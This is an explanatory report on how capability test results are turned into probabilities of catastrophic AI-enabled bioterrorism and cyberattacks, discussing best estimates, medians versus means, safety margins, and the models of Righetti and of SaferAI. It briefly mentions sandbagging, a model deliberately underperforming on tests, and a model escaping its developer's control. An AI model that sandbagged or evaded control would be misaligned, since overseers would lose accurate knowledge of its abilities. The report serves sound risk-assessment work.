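# How cautious should estimates of catastrophic AI misuse be?

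## How a capability test becomes a probability of harm

Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm on a very large scale. Most work on it concerns biological attacks and large cyberattacks. Before releasing a new model, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test it for skills that could help an attacker, and the results help them decide whether to release it and what safeguards to add. To turn a test result into a probability of harm, someone has to assume how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, and there is little history to check those assumptions against.

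People disagree about how cautious the assumptions should be. Some want the most accurate estimate available, stated with its uncertainty. Others want developers to assume the worst wherever evidence is missing, and some think the most severe harms should get more weight than their average size would give them.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or can help a person do, in a dangerous field. The simplest kind is a set of questions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, testers question a model on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. They compare the model's score with a mark they set beforehand. A model that reaches the mark may have crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer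 has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

In an agent task, the model uses software tools to do something, such as find and exploit a flaw in a simulated network. It may fail on one run and succeed on the next, so *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security testing firm Irregular, recommends running each task several times. Irregular then plots the success rate at each level of difficulty as a curve. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve drops to a preset rate, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. Its level is "hard" if the cut-off is 10%, but somewhere between easy and medium if the cut-off is 50%.

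Trials with human participants come closer to measuring uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm when they have the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. But the trials stop well short of harm and measure success at an intermediate step. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, which used models from mid-2025, 153 participants did hands-on laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a sequence of steps.

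The 4.7 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the chance of success depends on the starting point. If 1% of people could have written the protocol with the internet alone, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that share to about 4.5%. If 10% could have, the share rises to about 34%.

These numbers are shares of questions, agent runs or trial participants, whereas a probability of harm is the chance of harm over a period such as a year. No test measures how many people will attempt harm in that period, what their targets and equipment will be, or what defences they will meet. A model can explain uranium enrichment to a user, for example, but cannot supply a centrifuge. CSIS uses the image of a ladder, on which a state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has very few. The same help from a model may therefore get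 the laboratory to the top but leave the novice near the ground.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also complain, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, that most public attempts to estimate AI risk go little further than measuring capabilities. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

### The basic formula

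A risk model is a chain of quantities that an analyst multiplies to estimate harm. In its shortest form:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt × average harm per success*

Expected harm is the average harm per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Models of bioterrorism by lone attackers and models of ransomware gangs must both include all three factors. If attackers can reach the same end by several routes, the analyst works out each route separately and adds the results.

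The harm that AI causes is the expected annual damage with the AI model minus the expected annual damage without it. With 20 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $5 billion of damage per success, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. If an AI model draws in new attackers who make four more attempts a year, and raises everyone's chance of success to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to 24 × 1.5% × $5 billion, or $1.8 billion, so the AI model accounts for $0.8 billion a year. A human trial can help estimate only the change from 1% to 1.5%, and only if the step it tested is the one that holds attackers back. Estimates of the 20 original attempts, the four extra ones and the $5 billion have to come from elsewhere, usually from judgement.

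Analysts must choose what to count as the world without the model. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a baseline that excludes every later AI model. An analyst who instead compared a new model with everything an attacker could use today, including rival AI models, would generally find a smaller difference on the same test.

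Multiplying averages can also understate the expected damage when the attackers who succeed most often also do the most damage. If amateurs make half of the 20 attempts, they might have a 0.2% chance of success and do $1 billion of damage when they succeed, while professionals make the other half, with a 1.8% chance and $9 billion. The averages are still 1% and $5 billion, so the formula gives $1 billion again. Calculating the expected damage for each group and adding the results gives $1.64 billion. Touzet and colleagues find that the public literature tends to overlook dependencies of this sort.

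### Two risks with the same average

A very different danger can have the same expected harm. An event with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and a cost of $1 trillion would also cost an average of $1 billion a year.

| | 20 attempts a year, 1% success, $5 billion each | 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 82% | 99.9% |
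| Chance of at least one loss in ten years | 87% | 1% |
| Largest possible loss in a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The two risks differ in the tail, the rare and very large outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution. Ten years of records would probably reveal the frequent attacks and give some idea of their cost, but would almost certainly include no trillion-dollar event. Even after a century, there would be a 90% chance that none had occurred. Someone who cares only about expected harm should pay the same to remove either risk. Whether that is the right attitude to the trillion-dollar loss is one of the main disagreements about how cautious to be.

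### Median, mean and interval

The example treated its inputs as known, but a real analyst might put the chance of success anywhere from one in a thousand to one in ten. The estimate of yearly harm then becomes a spread of possible values. The analyst thinks the true value has a 95% chance of being below the 95th percentile of that spread, and an even chance of being below the median, which is the 50th percentile. A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the analyst thinks it has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The mean is the average of all the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

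The median and mean of a symmetrical distribution are the same, but estimates of catastrophic harm are seldom symmetrical, because harm cannot fall below zero and can be very high. If yearly harm had ten equally likely values, nine of $10 million and one of $10 billion, the median would be $10 million. The mean would be just over $1 billion, about a hundred times as much, and nearly all of it would come from the $10 billion case.

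Something similar happens when an analyst multiplies several uncertain factors. The product tends towards a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve on which an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Suppose the median harm is $100 million a year and the 90% interval runs from $10 million to $1 billion. The mean is then about $270 million. If the analyst admits to knowing less and widens the interval to between $1 million and $10 billion, the median stays the same but the mean rises to about $5 billion, even though nothing about the attackers has changed. The analyst is now about 92% sure that the true value is below the mean, but the mean is still the right figure for expected harm.

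"Best estimate" can mean the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, or the mean, which is correct on average. With the wide interval, the two differ by a factor of 50. Best estimates are therefore usually expected to come with their uncertainty, because a reader can infer very little about the expected harm from "$100 million" alone.

### Three places for caution

An analyst or developer who wants to err on the safe side can do so when choosing the inputs, the number that summarises the result, or the rule for acting on it.

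An analyst can build caution into the inputs of a risk model by choosing pessimistic values. OpenAI does something like this when it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a dangerous request, and gives them the best supporting software available, to approximate the high end of what an attacker could get out of them. But pessimism compounds when inputs are multiplied. If an analyst takes three independent, equally uncertain, lognormally distributed factors and sets each at its 95th percentile, their product falls at about the 99.8th percentile. The chance that the true value is higher drops from 1 in 20 for each factor to about 1 in 450 for the product, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell that this has happened.

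An analyst can also add caution when choosing which summary number to report. With the narrower spread above, that number could be the median of $100 million, the mean of $270 million or the 95th percentile of $1 billion, all of which summarize the same beliefs. Readers can at least see this caution if the analyst names the percentile.

A developer can act cautiously while keeping its risk estimate as accurate as possible. For example, it might hold back a model once the estimated risk reaches a tenth of the level it would tolerate, to leave room for error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, provides for safety margins of this kind. OpenAI also says there that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

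Adding caution at more than one of these points causes trouble if people don't keep track of it. Tripling each of three factors multiplies the estimate by 27. If a manager then asks for the 95th percentile of the inflated result, and a regulator compares it with a limit that already includes a margin, nobody can easily say how safe the outcome is or what was given up for the extra caution. Older industries have not settled on one practice either. Touzet and colleagues found uses of risk modelling that range from conservative design margins to best-estimate risk profiles.

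### Two meanings of "conservative"

In safety engineering, a conservative assumption overstates the danger. For example, an engineer might design a bridge for heavier lorries than will ever cross it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the word this way when it considers sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. One response it lists is to take a "conservative upper bound" of the results obtained without sandbagging.

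Some AI safety researchers use "conservative" in the opposite sense. The worst behaviour that testers draw out of a model is a minimum for the worst it could do, since a more skilful or more patient attacker might draw out more. Tests therefore tend to understate the worst case, and these researchers call this a conservative bias, as one might call a scientist conservative for claiming no more than the data show. OpenAI accepts the underlying point and treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. To avoid confusion, this report uses the word only in the engineer's sense from here on, meaning that an estimate, if wrong, is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

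### How bad is "severe"?

The probability of catastrophe also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, had the same order of economic damage but referred only to "many individuals" harmed or killed.

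California's lawmakers chose a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the conduct the law covers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The drafters lowered the casualty figure to 50 from the 100 in an earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed.

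OpenAI now uses both scales. For legal purposes, its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework's higher bar may not last, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising that framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it to its newest model on September 1.

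OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm is at least 100 times California's threshold, and the attacks in the toy example fall between the two. Each $5 billion attack is large enough to meet California's definition, and the chance of at least one in a year is 18%. The chance that these attacks meet OpenAI's definition is zero, because even if all 20 attempts succeeded, the damage would total $100 billion. The trillion-dollar event meets both definitions and has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year.

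## The case for best estimates: modelling bioterrorism

Supporters of best estimates want the analyst to be accurate and open about uncertainty, and to leave caution to the decision-maker. Righetti (2025) takes this approach in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He converts the result of a hypothetical laboratory trial into an estimate of deaths per year. He intends the estimate to inform others' decisions about AI models.

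One argument for keeping caution out of an estimate is that people will have to compare it with other estimates. Righetti writes that tens of thousands of deaths a year are grave, but that natural pandemics and global health also need attention, and he asks for "action, but not overreaction". A hidden safety margin in the bioterrorism estimate alone would skew the comparison. He admits that the evidence is thin, and that experts can start from similar models and reach very different estimates, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism. But companies still have to make decisions about their AI models, and people can at least challenge explicit assumptions.

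Righetti models only one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

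### Six inputs and where they come from

The model is a longer version of the basic formula. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an attack by multiplying the number of people with the education and money to try by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and the share who would want to cause an epidemic in a given year. He then multiplies by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and by the number of deaths if it does.

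The headcounts have the best data behind them. Righetti starts with official US statistics on degrees, removes people who could not afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. He estimates about 150,000 people with a relevant biology PhD, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and 200 million others.

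He had much less evidence about laboratory success, because he knew of no public study that had measured how well non-experts do such work. An earlier assessment by 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A survey he helped to run implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. As a rough check, he looked at error rates in other skilled procedures, including surgery. He settled on 1% for graduates (90% interval 0.1–4%) and 20% for PhDs (5–50%).

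Those percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long terrorists had spent preparing past plots, then checked the pattern against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He assumes that 32% of people willing to try for a month would last three months, and 8% would last a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient novices would therefore create few new attackers. To make a large difference, it would have to help the people who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

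He relies on reference classes for the practical obstacles. These are sets of comparable past events whose success rate serves as a starting point. In one database, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. He also considers elaborate heists, where 18 of 23 succeeded, and plots against US presidents, where only 2 of 32 even injured the target. None of these is very close to the case he is modelling.

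Righetti then has to allow for a link between two of the inputs. A novice who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average, and so more likely to manage the rest. Multiplying by the average novice's chance would therefore make the answer too low. Righetti raises the figure by judgement instead of modelling the link, but his figures for novices are inconsistent. He gives 50% in the text, but uses 26% in some places in the tables and 33% in others.

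The hardest quantity to estimate is the share of people who would want to do this. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million a year for biology PhDs, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, and he thinks the true figures for the first two groups could be ten times higher or lower. His comparisons include past bioweapon plotters who might have chosen a contagious agent if they could, and attempts to assassinate US presidents, at about 0.1 per million Americans a year. Public records may miss many cases. For one poison, they imply about one US case every three years, but some specialists told him there were more than ten a year.

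The survey respondents gave much higher rates of intent, between 1 and 100 per million for biology PhDs. Righetti found some of these answers unreasonable, suspected that people had misread the question, and treated the survey as an upper bound. He also gave the survey little weight when estimating the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, where the answers fell into two opposed clusters. His own estimate of that chance is about 20%, based on a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which multiply to 16%. He withholds much of his reasoning for security, so outsiders can't check it.

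He bases the death toll on the record of natural epidemics, taking an average of 2.5 million deaths with an interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

He combines these inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation. He gives each input a distribution instead of a single value, and a computer draws one value from each distribution and multiplies them, repeating this 100,000 times. He then takes percentiles from the distribution of results. He estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people would be able to carry out such an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%), and there would be 2,000 deaths a year (146 to 35,000).

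### A trial result put through the model

Righetti's main scenario starts from the results of two imagined tests. In the first, researchers give some science graduates three months in a laboratory with the best AI models, in versions that don't refuse risky questions. A comparison group gets the internet and AI models from about 2023. The share who succeed at the laboratory work is 10 percentage points higher in the first group, so if 1% succeed without the newer models, 11% succeed with them. In the second test, AI models help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9, or satisfactory. Both tests use models without additional safeguards because Righetti wants decision-makers to see how much difference the safeguards would make.

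The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000). He puts the cost of the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of preventing a death. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, deaths would reach 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000).

The table shows Righetti's central inputs, with an arrow wherever the scenario changes them. The last row is this report's own multiplication.

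| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

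Adding up the last row and multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% before the change and 1.1% after, close to the simulation's results. Before the change, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk. Afterwards, science graduates account for 60%, because there are so many of them.

But the trial would have measured only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11%. If only that input changes, the chance of an epidemic goes from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the full increase. The other two-thirds comes from changes Righetti adds by judgement. He assumes that an AI model able to help graduates this much would also double the success rate of PhDs and multiply that of everyone else by ten. He also assumes that twice as many graduates and others would try once they knew their chances had improved.

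The planning test doesn't change any figure in the table. Righetti keeps the 26% because he reasons that the newly capable graduates would be less able on average than the few who could have succeeded unaided, and that the AI model's planning help would roughly make up for this.

These additions are defensible, because an AI model that coaches novices through difficult laboratory work would probably be of some use to other people too, and leaving out the indirect effects would mean assuming they were zero. Righetti shows how much they matter by varying the inputs. Raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves deaths below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also wanted to try each year, deaths would exceed 100,000. A developer with a real trial result would still rely on judgement for most of the estimated increase.

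### What the reviewers made of it

Because so much depended on his own judgement, Righetti paid 11 people to work through the model with their own numbers. Six were subject experts, chosen partly for their differing published views, and five were superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. He advised them to spend about five hours on it. They gave a range for every input, saw the resulting estimate, and could replace it with a final estimate of their own. They could then revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone else's.

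The table gives the median of the reviewers' final estimates beside Righetti's figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| The same, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
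| The same, with AI help | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers broadly agreed with him, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. They agreed less about the effect of AI, which the model is meant to estimate. He estimates that AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, while the group medians imply 6,000 for all reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. Subtracting one median from another is crude, because the median reviewer may be a different person in each row. The experts' medians are also not very consistent with each other, since the chance of an epidemic tripled while the death toll rose by less than half.

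The reviewers were also not independent of Righetti, because they had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered. He acknowledges the trade-off between informing people and anchoring them to his figures. Some of their ranges still did not overlap. One reviewer expected AI to have an even stronger effect than others did, while another could not see it solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. A third complained about the procedure: "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

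The summary on GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* has another set of figures, in which the yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. The discrepancy is small compared with the width of the intervals, but anyone quoting the model should say which version they mean.

### "Expected deaths" that are medians

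A bigger problem is that Righetti's summary numbers, the 2,000 and the 14,000, are medians, though he calls them "expected deaths". In the caption of his summary chart, he identifies the plotted values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and he later calls the 2,000 the median.

His headline figures are also some evidence of this. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average comes to 3,750 deaths a year, not 2,000. The 2.5 million is roughly the mean of his distribution for the death toll, and the median is about 1 million.

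He does not report the mean of the simulated deaths, but it is possible to estimate it. The following is this report's own arithmetic, and it assumes that the simulated results are roughly lognormal. For a lognormal distribution,

*mean = median × e^(σ²/2)*

where σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval is 3.29σ wide on that scale, so for the baseline σ is ln(35,000/146) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.67. That makes the mean about four times the median. The multiplier for the AI scenario is almost the same, at 4.1.

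| | Median (Righetti) | Mean (lognormal fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | about 8,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI help | 14,000 | about 58,000 |
| Increase | 12,000 | about 50,000 |
| Value of the increase | about $100 billion | about $440 billion |

The lognormal fit is only approximate. In the AI scenario, the interval extends further above the median than a lognormal distribution would allow, which suggests an even higher mean, but a firm limit on the size of an epidemic would lower it. Even so, a factor of four is too large to ignore.

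Both columns describe the same beliefs, but the mean is the better summary for Righetti's purpose. He wants to compare bioterrorism with natural pandemics and other demands on public money, and such comparisons normally use average losses. The subtraction in the table also works for means, because the average increase is the difference between the two averages, while the difference between two medians need not be the median increase.

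Righetti warned his reviewers that rare outcomes could dominate the average. His example was an invented attack with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is just over a million deaths, and about 96% of it comes from the last case. Yet his headline figures are medians, which would hardly change if the worst outcomes became ten times worse.

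Whether an analyst reports the median or the mean could affect a decision. Righetti compares his yearly figures with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and finds that the scenario qualifies. The deaths meet the definition by either measure, but the dollar damage is well within OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" by the mean and just short of it by the median. An analyst can sincerely aim for a best estimate and still report only a quarter of the expected harm by choosing the median.

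Greater uncertainty can raise the mean without changing the median. The 11 reviewers as a group gave the same baseline median as Righetti, 2,000 deaths, but with a wider interval. The same fit gives their figures a mean of about 14,000, compared with his 8,000. That calculation is rougher because the reviewers' interval combines the middle answers of different people.

### Asking for the probability directly

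An analyst can also skip the chain of inputs and ask people for the final probability. This is a simple form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists or forecasters. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Righetti used the study's survey for several of his inputs, so the two estimates share some evidence as well as an author.

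The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Each participant estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had achieved particular test results by early 2026.

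The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year, twice Righetti's figure. Righetti says he did not know this result when he made his estimate, and suggests laboratory accidents, which he left out, explain part of the gap. But the study counted only epidemics ten times deadlier than his minimum, which should have made its figure lower.

The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI models matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to do the laboratory work of making a virus. This order is odd, because giving half of all non-experts a practical skill sounds far more dangerous than getting a high score on a written test. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that the AI model was powerful in many other ways, or perhaps people cannot tell 1.25% from 1.5% when guessing about something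 so rare. Either way, the forecasts are better evidence for a risk several times higher than the baseline than for any exact figure.

The experts also expected safeguards to work. In the scenario where half of non-experts gain the skill, their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round refusals and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. That removes about nine-tenths of the increase. As a rough estimate, cutting the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, because each epidemic in the study kills at least 100,000 people. With Righetti's average epidemic of 2.5 million deaths, it would save about 21,000. However, the study did not test any safeguards, so these forecasts reflect only the experts' opinions about how well they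 would perform.

### How the forecasts compared with events

Nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2028, but the participants also predicted when AI would reach the capabilities in the scenarios. Most expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, when the researchers tested it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks it likely that AI had also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

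This error affects the risk estimate, because the 0.3% baseline came from people who mostly thought the test result was years away. Once the result occurred, an expert who stood by the conditional forecast should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%, five times the baseline. The alternative was to decide that the test meant less than it had seemed to. A best estimate can go out of date within months, and someone who had assumed the worst about AI progress would have been closer to the truth in this case.

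The next check, the hands-on laboratory trial mentioned earlier, pointed the other way. An organisation called Active Site ran it in 2025 and found no significant benefit from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this is only weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

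The forecasters also said they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found that AI made participants five times as likely to succeed. In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 5%, and changing nothing else, multiplies the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1.8. This close agreement is encouraging, but it covers only the direct effect of the skill and none of the indirect effects that make up most of his scenario.

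The outbreak forecasts themselves will be much harder to score. Suppose 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic. A forecaster who had put the risk at 0.3% gave that outcome a 99.7% chance, and one who had put it at 1.5% gave it 98.5%. That result would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.01.

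## The case for best estimates: modelling cyberattacks

Estimates of cyber damage can draw on more data than estimates of bioterrorism, because there have been very few bioterrorist attacks, while cybercriminals extort thousands of companies a year. Police forces and security firms publish figures on these crimes, which can also show when an estimate is wrong.

The most detailed attempt at such an estimate comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with AI models at two levels of ability. They publish specific numbers so that experts can point to the one they dispute. A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adds that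 numbers can be checked against events. If an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, someone can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

The method has six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into measurable factors, and estimates what those factors would be without AI. The analyst then picks indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, asks experts how each factor would change at each score, and combines the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

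### Nine scenarios

To choose the scenarios, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method. They keep combinations that are realistic, common in the historical record and likely to change with AI, and drop near-duplicates. They grade the attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND.

| Attackers | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
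| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; theft and resale of login details |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Overloading a company's online services; ransomware against a smaller firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| A leading cyber-capable institution | Disrupting a regional power company; disrupting a much larger one |
| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

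The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. This is the basic formula with the number of attempts split into attackers and attempts per attacker.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage of the attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, sorts their actions into 14 stages. Murray and colleagues generally include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, and they assume that an attacker must pass every stage they include. They ask for the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the one before, so their figures can reflect that an attacker who has got that far is probably doing well.

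### The baseline for one ransomware scenario

The third step is easiest to follow in the scenario that Murray and colleagues publish in most detail. In it, groups of about ten criminals break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal and lock their data, and demand a ransom. Each group is an "affiliate" that rents its ransomware from a larger gang.

No register of such groups exists, so Murray and colleagues start by assuming there are 700 affiliates of all kinds. They then assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, and that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both steal and lock data. About 29% of ransomware attackers get in by the route this scenario covers, which leaves about ten groups.

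Their 90% interval for that number runs from 1 to 40. They get the 1 by setting several shares low together, and the 40 by setting them high. If the shares are independent and each is set near the edge of its plausible range, the interval covers more than 90% of the probability, because the shares are unlikely to all be that low or all be that high at once. Pessimistic inputs compound for the same reason.

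Attempts are harder to count because the records mostly list victims. One published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 would imply about 160,000 a year per criminal. Murray and colleagues suspect that such totals include every scan or phishing email, so they make three rough calculations of their own. The working hours of a ten-person group would allow about 150 serious attempts a year. Known successes, divided by an assumed 10% success rate, imply 350. A group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. They settle on 200, but two of the three calculations depend on the success rate, which the model is also supposed to estimate.

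| Factor, without AI | Most likely value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance of passing the technical stages | 6.4% | – |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 30% | 15–50% |

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the most likely values for nine technical stages, which range from 50% to 90%. It is lower than the 10% that Murray and colleagues assumed when estimating attempts.

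With these values, the groups make 2,000 attempts a year and succeed in about 128, and about 38 victims pay. The groups aim for an average ransom of about $100,000, so they collect $3.8 million a year. The model also counts victims' recovery costs. Every $100,000 of recovery costs per successful attack would add about $13 million a year, so the total depends more on recovery costs than on ransoms.

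Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate of the mean. The intervals for groups and attempts extend further above their most likely values than below them, so a simulation that uses the whole intervals should give a somewhat higher mean.

The records allow a partial check of the model. It implies about 13 successful attacks per group per year, while Murray and colleagues' figures for two large gangs, LockBit and RansomHub, suggest three to six victims per affiliate. A ten-person group might well manage more attacks than an affiliate who works alone, but nobody knows how many people make up the average affiliate. Although there is more data on cybercrime than on bioterrorism, analysts still have to guess several of the most important quantities.

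### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

For the fourth step, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward. It has no reliable difficulty measure, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a sample.

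Murray and colleagues then convert a score into the hardest task that an AI model can solve. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 Cybench tasks, and it solved about 20. Murray and colleagues count the untested tasks as failures, which gives a score of 48% on the 42 tasks in the online collection. They then assume that the model can solve the easiest 48%. The hardest of those took the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the human experts in the study gave estimates for only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest of the five below that level took humans 11 minutes. The human estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a model noticeably weaker than the one Anthropic tested.

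The conversion for BountyBench is cruder. The best AI agent in Murray and colleagues' data, from OpenAI, had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They treat this as equivalent to finding the 14 easiest, because the five ranks add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. But the agent had found only two of the 14 easiest, along with three much harder ones. Reducing the results to a single point on a difficulty scale hides this uneven pattern, which might lead experts to different conclusions if they saw it.

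In the fifth step, experts estimate how much each level of ability would change each factor. Murray and colleagues asked for estimates on only five of the nine technical stages, because attackers already pass the other four at least 85% of the time. Suppose the experts thought an AI model would add 10 percentage points to the chance of passing each of the five. The overall chance of technical success would double, from 6.4% to 13%. If nothing else changed, about 80 victims a year would pay instead of 38, and total ransoms would rise from $3.8 million to $8 million.

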